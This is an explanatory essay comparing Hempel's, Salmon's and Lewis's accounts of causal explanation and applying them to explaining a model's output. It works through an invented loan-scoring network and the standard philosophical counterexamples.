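# Three accounts of causal explanation and what they imply for explaining the outputs of AI models

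## What an explanation of a model's output has to do

A causal explanation answers a why-question by citing causes, as in "the window broke because a rock hit it." Courts, engineers, historians and scientists in most fields give such explanations every day, but philosophers still have not settled what makes one correct. Three accounts, published between the 1970s and 2003, have shaped much of the argument. Wesley Salmon held that an explanation traces the physical process that produced an event. David Lewis held that it gives information about what the event depended on, and James Woodward held that it shows how the outcome would change if someone intervened on the factors it cites.

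The dispute now matters in practice, because lenders, hospitals and public offices use computer models whose outputs affect people who then ask why. Loans are the standard example. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, points out that the law in at least Germany and the United States forbids lenders to refuse a loan because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, and that rejected applicants have a right to an explanation as a guard against abuse. If a model produced the refusal, somebody has to explain its output, which raises the question of what would count as an explanation.

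Philosophers call the event or fact to be explained the *explanandum*, and what is offered to explain it the *explanans*. In the case of the window, the breaking is the explanandum and the rock is the explanans. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, applies both terms to machine learning and shows that the explanandum can be many different things. Someone may want to know why one person received a particular output, why the model behaves as it does over all its inputs, or why its training turned out as it did. Even the first question is imprecise. A full answer to "Why did this applicant get a refusal?" would in principle include the whole history behind the refusal, whereas an answer to "Why did this applicant get a refusal rather than an approval?" can include much less.

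Explaining a single event differs from explaining a general pattern. We can ask why a particular oar looks bent in water, or why light bends whenever it passes from air into water. Similarly, we can ask why a lending model refused one applicant, or how it generally treats people in debt.

Explanations also differ in whether they cite what led to something or what it consists of. Salmon called these the *etiological* and *constitutive* aspects of an explanation. For example, a gas may have a low pressure because someone let it expand into a larger container, which is an etiological explanation. A constitutive explanation would say that the pressure consists of molecules striking the walls. For a model's output, an etiological explanation starts from the inputs, or further back from the training, and a constitutive explanation describes the parts and operations that make up the calculation.

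### Hempel's model and two cases against it

Modern discussion of explanation starts from a proposal that makes little use of the word "cause". In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) say that to explain an event is to derive a description of it from general laws and statements of the particular circumstances. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops briefly and then rises fast. Heat reaches the glass tube first, so the glass expands and leaves more room for the mercury. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands considerably more than the glass did, and the column rises. The laws concern the expansion of glass and mercury and the slow passage of heat through glass. The circumstances are that the thermometer has a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws and circumstances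 together imply that the column will fall and then rise.

In Hempel and Oppenheim's account, an explanation derives the explanandum E from an explanans, which consists of laws L₁, …, Lᵣ and circumstances C₁, …, Cₖ. They set four conditions. E must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain at least one general law that the derivation needs, it must be testable, at least in principle, by observation or experiment, and it must be true. The account covers patterns as well as events. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth. Prediction has the same form, and on this view it differs from explanation only in that someone carries out the derivation before the event instead of after it.

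This is called the *deductive-nomological* model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". Hempel later added a version for statistical laws, in which a good explanation makes the event it explains highly probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the guiding idea in both versions is that we understand an event once we see that it was to be expected. The model appealed to Hempel and his allies partly because they considered causation an obscure notion. They hoped to rely on laws instead, understood as regularities of a certain kind, and to treat talk of causes as shorthand for laws.

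An argument can meet all four conditions and still explain nothing. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ, because light travels in straight lines. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the derivation seems a good explanation of the shadow's length. But the equation can also be rearranged as h = s × tan θ, so the pole's height can be derived from the shadow, the angle and the same law of light. Hardly anyone would accept that the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow.

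Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of the debate, credits the example to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger and gives the natural diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. Requiring the explanans to come earlier in time would not repair the model. Hempel considered this requirement and declined to add it, and another of the examples Salmon collects meets it but is still not an explanation. A falling barometer reading comes before a storm and allows us to predict it, but does not explain it, because a change in the atmosphere causes both.

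The second case concerns John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and Jones is such a man, so he does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows. One could deny that the generalization is a law, but that would require a principled test for laws, which Hempel admitted he did not have. The second condition does not obviously help either, because this derivation does need its law, even though a simpler derivation could use "no man becomes pregnant". Salmon allows that technical devices can block such cases where the laws are strict, but thinks the problem is worse where they are statistical. His broader complaint is that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

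The pills lack *explanatory relevance*, the relation that separates factors that matter to the explanandum from factors that were merely present. The flagpole case shows that this relation also has a direction, which a derivation need not follow. Some philosophers kept Hempel's idea of expectability and looked for a further condition to add. Salmon, Lewis and Woodward replaced expectability with a causal relation, and one can read their three accounts as rival answers to these two cases.

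### What is inside a model

A model, as discussed here, is a rule that turns numbers into numbers. The *inputs* are the numbers that describe a case, such as an applicant's income and debts. The *output* is the number or label the rule produces. The rule computes the output from the inputs using fixed numbers called *weights*. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behavior, since they set how much each aspect of the input counts.

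A neural network computes in stages called *layers*. A typical layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers the network computes along the way are called *activations*. The weights are the same for every applicant, but the activations generally differ.

*Training* is the procedure that sets the weights. In the basic case, which Räz describes, the developers have examples with known answers, such as past borrowers and whether they repaid. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's outputs and those answers. The developers then test the model on examples they held back. Nobody picks the weights one by one or needs to decide what an activation in the middle of the network should stand for.

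Deriving a model's output from its weights and inputs is not enough to explain it. Anyone who has these numbers can recompute each activation and arrive at the output with certainty. This is close to what Hempel asked for, with the weights as the laws and the inputs as the circumstances, though a purist would object that a set of weights describes one artifact and is not a law of nature. If derivation were enough, a record of the arithmetic would explain any output of a model with published weights.

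The case of John Jones gives one reason to doubt this. A printout contains all the numbers used in the calculation but does not mark which of them mattered to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason in a passage about gases. Suppose someone traced each of the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a container as the gas expanded and settled at its new pressure. This complete record would still omit a fact that seems explanatory, that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same pressure. Similarly, a record of one run of a network does not include what the output would have been for other inputs. The owner of the weights can find out through further runs, but somebody has to choose which runs are worth making.

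Another, simpler difficulty is that most of the numbers in a model come without an interpretation. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) represent models as diagrams of boxes and wires, and they note that anyone can draw a neural network this way, down to the single unit, without making it any more intelligible. The inputs and outputs usually mean something to us, but someone has to supply an interpretation for the units in between. The gap also matters outside philosophy. In *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on that year's International AI Safety Report, heise online lists the lack of research into how models function among the obstacles to managing their risks.

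### The model's decision and the world it describes

"Why did the model predict that this borrower would default?" and "why do borrowers default?" are different questions, but an answer to the first is easily mistaken for an answer to the second. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a person's risk of a stroke within five years from their age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index, and puts one person's risk at 15 percent. A *feature attribution* method, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to the output, gives +0.2 to exercise habits and −0.1 to body mass index. Even if the 15 percent is exactly right, it would be foolish to plan a healthier life around these numbers. They describe how the model's output varies with its inputs, but when a person changes how much they exercise, other things about them change too. The model may also have learned a correlation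 that the person can't use to lower their risk by changing their habits.

Which of the two questions matters depends on who is asking. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of one attribution method. The first gives credit only to inputs that the model uses. The second spreads credit over inputs that are correlated in the data, including some that the model may ignore. Using records from the lending site LendingClub, they let hypothetical applicants change up to ten of their top-ranked inputs to the average value. The predicted odds of default fell far more when the first version ranked the inputs. They then took gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The second version identified more of the 40, because their sparse model tended to use only a few genes from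 each correlated group. So the first version suits a refused applicant who wants an account of the lender's model, while the second suits a biologist who cares little about the model and wants candidate genes to test.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the two questions remain separate however good models become. We check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and we check whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the model's output, by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests how the phenomenon itself works, so even perfect results on both leave open whether the model reaches the right answers by the same process as nature. This seems right, because two different mechanisms can agree in all their results. Oh and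 Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses about the world, as long as independent theory or experiment supports them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists as a separate type of mistake the case where someone identifies a real cause inside the model and wrongly implies that it is a cause in the world.

When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, explaining the model's output also explains why the bank refused an applicant. It does not explain who repays loans. In an example from Tull and colleagues, the bank tells an applicant that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have secured the loan. Buying pets might then help the applicant get the loan, but it would not improve their ability to repay it.

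### The loan model

The running example is an invented lending model, simple enough to work through by hand. The fact to be explained is the bank's refusal of one applicant. Whether that applicant would have repaid is a separate question. The model has four inputs: income I and debt D, both in thousands, the number of missed payments M, and the application form's number K. The weights are chosen rather than learned through training.

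Layer 1 computes one new activation, a, which is the amount by which debt exceeds 10, or zero if it does not. Layer 2 copies a as c and computes b, which is 8 times the number of missed payments, minus a, or zero if that is negative. The score S is income minus c minus b, and the bank grants the loan if S is at least 25. Income and missed payments pass unchanged to the steps that use them. The form number also passes through both layers, and the final step multiplies it by zero.

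The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and one missed payment.

| Step | Rule | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | a = max(0, D − 10) | max(0, 20 − 10) = 10 |
| Layer 2 | c = a | 10 |
| Layer 2 | b = max(0, 8M − a) | max(0, 8 − 10) = 0 |
| Score | S = I − c − b | 30 − 10 − 0 = 20 |
| Decision | grant if S ≥ 25 | 20 < 25, refuse |

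## Salmon's mechanistic account

Salmon first tried to handle the case of John Jones and his pills with statistics. In 1971 he proposed that, within a group A, a factor C is *statistically relevant* to an outcome B if B is more or less probable with C than without it, that is, if P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A and not C). Men never become pregnant, whether or not they take birth control pills, so among men the pills are statistically irrelevant to pregnancy.

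But two things can vary together even when neither affects the other. In *Causality and Explanation*, Salmon (1997) describes a businesswoman who usually takes the 8:00 bus to her office and makes herself instant coffee when she arrives. On days when she takes the 7:00 bus instead, she meets a colleague from another site and finds freshly brewed coffee waiting. The early bus is statistically relevant to the coffee and to the colleague's visit, but it causes neither. All three result from an appointment that her secretary made by telephone the day before.

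By 1984, when he published *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon had concluded that explanatory relevance is a causal notion that statistics alone cannot capture. Hempel had written that explanations show that events fit into a "nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon proposed revising this to say that explanations show "how they fit into a causal nexus" (quoted in Hitchcock's 1995 paper *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*). He then had to say what a causal nexus consists of.

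### Processes and marks

Salmon starts from processes rather than events. A process is anything that keeps a fairly constant character over time, such as a flying ball, a pulse of light or a shadow moving along a wall. A *causal process*, such as the ball, can carry an influence from one place to another, unlike a *pseudo-process*, such as the shadow.

In *Causality without Counterfactuals*, Salmon (1994) illustrates the difference with a spotlight that rotates in the middle of a circular building. If you hold a red filter in the beam, the light is red from there to the wall. If you hold the filter at the wall, the spot turns red as it passes and white again once it moves on. Only the beam transmits the mark. This distinction is necessary in physics because, with a powerful enough light and a distant enough wall, the spot could move faster than light. This would not violate relativity, since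 nobody could use the spot to send a message from one part of the wall to another.

The 1984 test is more exact. It considers a process that would keep some characteristic Q between two points, A and B, if nothing interacted with it. A single local interaction at A changes Q to Q′. The process transmits this mark if it shows Q′ at B and at every point in between, with no further intervention to maintain it. A process is causal if it *can* transmit a mark, whether or not anyone has marked it. A baseball in flight qualifies, because a scuff the pitcher made with sandpaper stays on the ball.

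Salmon thought this answered David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who looked for a connection between cause and effect and found none. For Salmon, the causal process is the connection. A process transmits a mark just by having it *at* each point along its path *at* the corresponding time, without any hidden power pushing the mark along. Salmon called this the "at-at" theory.

Salmon also had to explain how changes arise. He calls it a *causal interaction* when two processes cross and both change in ways that last beyond the crossing, as when two cars collide and both come away with bent fenders. Two beams of light can cross without interacting, because they distort each other only where they overlap.

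### Explanations as structures in the world

In his 1984 theory, Salmon kept statistical relevance as the first of two stages. Suppose several guests fall ill after a picnic. In the first stage, an investigator looks for factors that change the probability of illness and divides the guests by those factors until no further division would change the probability. She may find that guests who ate the chicken fell ill far more often. In the second stage, she traces the processes behind this pattern, such as bacteria travelling with the chicken into the guests' stomachs. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, an essay on Salmon's book, Woodward takes Salmon to mean that the first stage supplies evidence and only the second explains. Hitchcock finds some passages that support this reading and others in which Salmon includes the statistics among the things to be explained.

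Salmon also gave up Hempel's demand for high probability. He thought we could explain why a carbon-14 atom decayed within a short interval by citing, among other things, its low probability of doing so. On this view, the same facts would have explained the atom's survival if it had not decayed. Woodward finds this hard to accept and suggests that a statistical theory explains only why the event had a certain probability.

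These views reflect a general picture of explanation that Salmon called *ontic*. On this picture, the causal structure that produced an event explains it, and that structure exists whether or not anyone knows about it. On an *epistemic* picture such as Hempel's, an explanation is an argument that gives someone grounds to expect the event. Salmon (2000), in *Causation*, calls the entire network of processes and interactions in a region its "complete causal structure". He compares it with the philosopher Peter Railton's "ideal explanatory text", which would include every fact relevant to an event, but insists that his own structure is a physical thing and not a text.

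In practice we describe only a small part of this structure. When someone asks why a window broke, we mention the baseball but not its collisions with air molecules. If they ask why the pitch curved, we have to mention the air. Salmon accepts that these choices depend on our interests. But the processes we cite must have been there whatever our interests are, so an explanation can be wrong even if it satisfies everyone who hears it.

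### From marks to conserved quantities

Nancy Cartwright found a problem with the mark test. If someone puts a red lens on the rotating spotlight a few nanoseconds before the filter at the wall turns the spot red, the spot stays red afterwards, as if it had transmitted the mark. To exclude such cases, Salmon had to add the requirement that the spot would have stayed white without the filter. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. Philip Kitcher argued in 1989 that these counterfactuals were central to the theory, and that Salmon could in principle do without the processes. This criticism was damaging because Salmon wanted a fully objective account of causation, and he thought counterfactuals were notoriously dependent on context.

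Some shadows also pass the test. Kitcher gave one example and Salmon gave another, in which a truck drives along a sunny road and casts its shadow on the verge. When an overhanging branch dents the roof, the shadow changes shape and keeps its new shape. It would have kept the old one if the truck had missed the branch. Some genuine causal processes, on the other hand, fail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* mentions sound waves, which cannot exist without constant interaction with a medium, so it makes little sense to ask how they would behave without interactions.

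Dowe (1992) raised other objections, including that Salmon never made clear what counts as a characteristic. For example, early in the morning the leading edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow is closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. Later it is no longer closer to the bridge, and this change lasts, so the shadow seems to have acquired and transmitted a mark.

Dowe's remedy was to forget about marks and look at what causal processes carry. Physicists recognize certain *conserved quantities*, such as momentum, electric charge and energy (counting mass as energy), whose total in an isolated system stays the same. Salmon adopted this idea in 1994, at first preferring quantities that are the same for all observers. By 1997 he had settled on conserved quantities and three definitions:

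- A causal interaction occurs where the paths of objects through space and time cross and the objects exchange a conserved quantity.
- A causal process is the path of an object that transmits some nonzero amount of a conserved quantity at every moment.
- An object transmits a quantity between two points if and only if it has the same fixed amount at both points and everywhere in between, and no interaction along the way exchanges that quantity.

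A flying ball has momentum, while a shadow has a shape and a speed but no momentum, energy or charge. The third definition also excludes the spot of light. Each patch of wall that the spot reaches receives energy, but that energy comes directly from the spotlight, so the spot does not transmit it. Marks remain useful for finding causal processes, as radioactive tracers show, but they are no longer part of the definition.

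Salmon hoped that this version would need no counterfactuals. Suppose a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same time, and the window breaks. We could say that the ball broke it because the window would have survived the molecule alone. Salmon instead compares momentum. The ball and the broken glass together have about as much momentum after the collision as the ball had before it, and far more than the molecule had.

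Salmon probably did not get rid of counterfactuals and causal notions entirely. Hitchcock points out that a conserved quantity is one that stays constant in a closed system, and that a closed system seems to be one that has no causal interactions with its surroundings. If so, defining causal interactions in terms of conserved quantities is circular. Later writers have tried to define closed systems purely by whether the quantity inside changes along with the quantity outside, which may avoid the circularity.

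### The standard and the chalk mark

On Salmon's account, a good explanation cites processes that really occurred, follows them without gaps from the cause to the event being explained, and leaves out pseudo-processes. This gives the right result for the barometer, because causal processes run from the change in the atmosphere to both the falling reading and the storm, but none runs from the reading to the storm. It also gives the right result when a stray bullet shatters a window that a baseball is about to hit. The ball never touches the glass, so it has no part in the explanation, even though it would have broken the window a moment later.

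The flagpole case is harder. Light that just clears the top of the pole travels on to the ground and fixes the edge of the shadow, so we can trace a process between the pole and the shadow. But the three definitions do not determine which is the cause, so they alone do not solve this case, one of the two that defeated Hempel's model. Salmon left the direction of causation out of the definitions deliberately and looked for it elsewhere, for instance in the statistical patterns that common causes produce.

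They do not solve the other problem either, as Hitchcock showed with a game of pool. A player rubs blue chalk on her cue and strikes the cue ball, which picks up a blue spot, rolls into the eight ball and knocks it into a corner pocket. We can trace each collision and each ball's path, which is everything Salmon asks for. But the cue ball acquired both momentum and chalk from the cue and kept both marks as it rolled, and only the momentum explains why the eight ball went in.

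Switching to conserved quantities does not help, because the cue ball also carries angular momentum and electric charge, and the definitions do not single out its linear momentum. The John Jones example also remains a problem. He interacted with the pills, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they dissolved and their components entered his bloodstream. Every link in that chain is a causal process, yet the pills are irrelevant to his not being pregnant.

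The form number in the loan model is like the chalk mark. If we treat the steps of the model's calculation as causal processes, which is open to dispute, a complete trace would include the form number even though the final step multiplies it by zero.

Salmon conceded the point in 1997. Since giving up his purely statistical theory, he had held that statistical relevance does not explain without connecting processes. He now held that explanation needs both, and he called his neglect of statistical relevance a mistake. For example, shouts from the players reach the window just as the ball does, but windows seldom break when only shouts hit them. Similarly, the pills do not change Jones's chances of pregnancy. Salmon adds that Jones has no ovaries or uterus, so the interactions that pregnancy requires cannot take place.

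The amended account does much better, provided we compare applicants with the same income, debt and missed payments. Suppose the lender numbers its forms in order and applicants' incomes fall during the year. Applicants with higher form numbers will then be refused more often, and the form number also passes through the calculation, so it seems to meet both conditions. Salmon can reply that the form number makes no difference among applicants who match on income, debt and missed payments.

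However, statistics often don't determine which comparisons are right. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, the three can show the same pattern of statistical relevance as if Y caused both X and Z. Knowing the processes may settle some of these cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that it will settle all of them, because a process can connect two properties without making one relevant to the other.

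Dowe has tried to define relevance in physical terms instead. Roughly, he requires a chain of interactions in which each change in a conserved quantity is tied to the next. If a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and later hits another ball, the charge is irrelevant to the collision because no interaction links it to the momentum. Applying this account to the earlier examples would require translating "has a chalk mark" into conserved quantities, and nobody has shown how to do the same for "takes birth control pills".

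The concession also brought Salmon closer to his rivals. He agreed that if B never happens in circumstances A without C, we can say that B would not have happened without C, and he was happy to test such counterfactuals by experiment. He objected only to judging them by intuitions about which imaginary worlds are most like ours, as in the theory Lewis had made famous.

### Absences

A gardener who fails to water a plant seems to cause its death, but no process runs from the gardener to the plant. Preventions raise the same difficulty, because no process can run to an event that never happens.

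Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, replies that these are cases of *quasi-causation*, a close relative of causation, rather than causation itself. Drying out killed the plant, and watering it would have interfered with the drying and prevented the death, so the failure to water it quasi-caused the death. Likewise, bumping a pool table prevents a ball from dropping if the bump interacts with the ball's motion and the ball would otherwise have dropped.

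Dowe does not think our intuitions can settle the matter, because they differ between cases that both involve an absence. People readily say that someone who holds a victim's head under water causes her death, although this works by preventing oxygen from reaching her. They are much less willing to say that someone who stays at home causes the death of penguins in the Antarctic by failing to fly there and stop a shark. Dowe thinks we can usually ignore the difference between causes and quasi-causes, since it is often hard to tell whether an absence is involved, and quasi-causes serve us just as well in planning, prediction and explanation.

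This reply saves the theory of causation but weakens the theory of explanation. If omissions explain as well as causes do, causal explanation must involve more than tracing processes. Dowe's definitions also bring back the counterfactuals that Salmon had worked to remove. Lenders routinely rely on absences, such as missed payments. We can trace the record of a missed payment through the lender's computers, but no process runs from the missing payment to that record.

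### Systems too large to trace

It is unclear how Salmon's account allows anyone to explain the pressure of a gas, since nobody can follow each molecule in it. Salmon regarded the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, as unexplanatory because it does not describe causal processes, and he preferred an explanation in terms of molecules. But Woodward points out that physicists who give this explanation do not trace individual molecules. They make general assumptions about how fast the molecules move and what happens when they collide, and then derive an equation for the gas as a whole.

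At the other extreme, someone could say that a gas consists of colliding molecules and that its behavior somehow results from this. That is true and cites real processes, but it explains almost nothing. Woodward asks how much more Salmon requires of an explanation, and why.

Salmon offers two replies. In 1997 he says we can treat collisions statistically when individual paths do not matter, as when we explain why a spinning ball curves through the air. In 2000 he goes further and lets us treat the gas in a container as a single unit for some purposes, so we can say that heating the gas raises its pressure. The details remain in the complete causal structure for anyone who needs them, for example to explain why a pollen grain jitters in water.

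These replies seem sensible, but they rely on a judgment about which details matter, and Salmon's theory of processes does not supply one. The problem is worse in fields far from physics. Woodward mentions psychologists who explain memory errors by how people store information, without describing any neurons. Salmon was not confident that his account suited psychology or the social sciences.

### Mechanisms as organized parts

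Later philosophers kept Salmon's idea that explanations describe how something works, but they took their examples mainly from biology and neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behavior through "the interaction of parts according to direct causal laws". *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one.

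On these definitions, an explanation of how the heart moves blood would name the chambers and valves, say what each does and show how their arrangement makes the blood flow one way. It would not need to mention energy or momentum. This makes the account easier to use outside physics, but it raises the question of relevance in a new form, because not everything in a heart helps it pump.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test, which he calls *mutual manipulability*, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) summarize it, a part's activity belongs if changing it can change the phenomenon as a whole and changing the phenomenon can change the part's activity. For example, a neuroscientist might silence a brain region to see whether an animal's memory gets worse, then give the animal a memory task to see whether the region becomes active.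 The changes must be interventions in Woodward's sense, which roughly means that a change to one thing can affect the outcome only through that thing.

The test excludes the form number from the mechanism. Suppose the phenomenon is the loan model's scoring of an application. If we set our applicant's c to 0 instead of 10 and leave everything else alone, the score rises from 20 to 30. If we give the model an application with a debt of 15 instead of 20, c becomes 5. So c passes both halves of the test and belongs to the mechanism. A new form number also changes the activation that holds it, but changing that activation leaves the score at 20, so the form number passes only half the test.

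Craver's test may not be coherent as he stated it. In a 2017 paper, which the blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes, Baumgartner and Casini argue that nobody can intervene on a whole and its part independently, because the whole includes the part. Harinen (2018), in *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, also argues that changes to the whole break the rules for ideal interventions. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, reject the charge that the test confuses causing something with being part of it.

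The objection seems right about the original wording, but it may not matter much to the experiments. A researcher who "changes the whole" normally does so by changing its input, such as the animal's task or the applicant's debt. The input affects the part, the part affects the output, and the researcher can test each step as ordinary cause and effect.

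## Lewis's counterfactual account

David Lewis had a theory of causation and a theory of explanation. His theory of causation, which he published in 1973 and revised in 2000, defines a cause by what would have happened without it. His theory of explanation, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that we explain an event by giving information about how it was caused. He says the paper does not rely on his own analysis of causation, and that Salmon connects explanation with causation in much the same way but has a very different view of causation. So an objection to one of Lewis's theories may not affect the other.

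### Closest possible worlds

The chalk on the cue ball seems irrelevant because the eight ball would have gone in without it. Similarly, John Jones would not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking the pills. Lewis built his theory of causation on this idea, which he found in Hume's remark that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

Philosophers had made little use of the remark because they could not say what makes a counterfactual true. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation* (2004), illustrate the difficulty with a match. It would light if someone struck it, but not if someone struck it where there was no oxygen. We hold the presence of oxygen fixed when judging the first claim but not the second. We cannot explain this difference by saying that we hold fixed whatever would still be true if someone struck the match, because that is another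 counterfactual.

Robert Stalnaker and Lewis avoided this circle by using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and ranking them by similarity to the actual world. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. It is also trivially true if A is impossible. Lewis believed that the other worlds are as real as ours, but most philosophers who use the method do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

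In the loan model, a world where only the applicant's income changes, from 30 to 35, is closer to ours than one where the bank also changes its weights. In the closer world the score is 35 − 10 − 0 = 25, so the bank grants the loan. The bank would therefore have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been 35, but a different form number would not have changed its decision.

The ranking needs care because it could otherwise make the barometer reading a cause of the storm. Someone could argue that if the reading had not fallen, the pressure would not have been low, and so there would have been no storm. This is called *backtracking*, because it changes the past to fit the supposition. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, accepts that people sometimes talk this way, but says that when we look for causes we should hold the past fixed, "even at the price of a miracle". By a miracle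 he means a small violation of the actual laws of nature. In the closest world where the reading does not fall, the pressure drops as before, the needle miraculously sticks, and the storm still comes. The same rule makes the flagpole's height a cause of its shadow's length but not the reverse, because a shorter shadow would not have meant a shorter pole.

Lewis did not want to rule out backward causation by definition, so he tried to derive this rule from similarity. In his ranking, exact agreement with our world over a large region of space and time outweighs a small, local miracle but not a large, widespread one. One test was the claim that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Critics objected that a world where some small accident prevents the war seems more like ours than a world at war. Lewis replied that a small miracle could make Nixon press the button,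 but only a large one could remove every trace of the press, and any remaining trace would keep that world's later history from matching ours exactly.

Adam Elga found that a smaller miracle could remove the traces. Suppose someone cracks an egg into a hot pan at eight o'clock. If we take the world as it is at five past, move a few molecules and run the laws of physics backwards, the egg sits in the pan rather than leaping back into its shell, and further back in time it is rotten. Nobody in this world cracked the egg, yet with one small miracle the world matches ours from five past eight onwards. Collins and colleagues find the argument very persuasive, but suggest that Lewis's followers could amend the ranking to take account of entropy. The problem affects only the theory of causation, since the theory of explanation can assume that causes have a direction.

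Lewis uses these counterfactuals to define causal dependence. An event e depends causally on another event c if both occurred and e would not have occurred without c. If chance is involved, e need only have been much less probable without c. The two events must also be distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other or implies it. Otherwise writing "rr" would be a cause of writing "Larry". An event c is a *cause* of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e, so c can be a cause even if e would have occurred without it.

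### Explanation as information

Lewis's main thesis in 1986 was that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". An event's causal history consists of the event and everything it depends on, directly or through other events. In Lewis's example, an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together caused a car crash. Each of these had its own causes, and so on, perhaps without end. The causal chains can also share a cause. The driver's recklessness, which goes back to his childhood, led to both his drunkenness and the bald tire.

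The causal history of a crash always has more links to fill in. The corner and the other car caused a swerve. The swerve, the tire and the ice caused a skid, and the drunk driver then braked, which made matters worse. These are only a few stages from the last second before the crash. When one person says that the tire was *the* cause and another says that it was the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks they may agree about the causal history, which includes both, but care about different parts of it, such as those someone could have fixed or those someone deserves blame for.

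Naming a cause is only one way to give information about a causal history. Some explanations are much more abstract. Lewis takes "we have lungs because they keep us alive" to mean that lungs came from whatever process produces life-sustaining organs, which leaves open whether that process was evolution or creation. Information can also be negative. If we learn that a CIA man was present only by coincidence when a head of state dropped dead, we learn that the recent causal history included no plot. Even the proverbially empty explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" excludes the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants secretly give each patient a real sedative.

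Lewis uses this variety to deal with explanations that seem not to be causal. In an example he got from Peter Railton, a star stops collapsing because no denser state is physically possible, not because anything pushes back. Lewis replies that we have still learned something about the causal history, namely that the stopping had no causes except those of the collapse. This makes his thesis very hard to refute, because if learning that causes are absent counts as causal information, it is difficult to see what would not count.

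Lewis accepts that Hempel's derivations from laws can explain an event by presenting some of its causes, but they cover only one part of its causal history, which may not be the part we want. Hempel had compared an explanation that leaves the laws indefinite to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis answers that a shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the seabed. We will never find it all, but every coin is worth having and is a clue to where others may lie. On this view, our ancestors could explain a great deal even if they seldom got the laws quite right.

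### Contrastive questions and the seven shortcomings

Since nobody can give the whole causal history, people who ask why something happened often indicate which part they want. One way is to ask a *contrastive* question, "why this rather than that?", which asks for the parts of the actual history that the alternative would not have shared. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979. If someone asked why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he could answer that Monash University had invited him. It would be wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, because although that was also a cause of the visit, it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other places. Similarly, if we ask why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving the loan, it does not help to hear that the applicant filled in a form.

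The distinction also helps with chance events such as the decay of a carbon-14 atom, which Salmon thought we could explain and Woodward thought we could not. On Lewis's view, we can explain why the atom decayed, because even a chance event has a causal history, but not why it decayed rather than survived, because both outcomes would have had the same history.

Lewis lists seven ways in which an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory. If a bank clerk is explaining the refusal to the applicant, they are as follows:

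1. The information is false, at least in part. For example, the clerk blames the form number.
2. The information is true, but there is too little of it, or it leaves very different possibilities open. The clerk says that the cause was either the debt or a typing error.
3. The information is true, but the clerk was guessing.
4. The applicant already knew it.
5. It is not the kind of information the applicant wants. The applicant asks about the debt and hears about the bank's computers.
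6. The applicant cannot absorb the information, because there is too much of it, or it comes in a jumble, or the clerk is unconvincing.
7. The applicant starts with a false belief about the refusal, and the clerk does not correct it.

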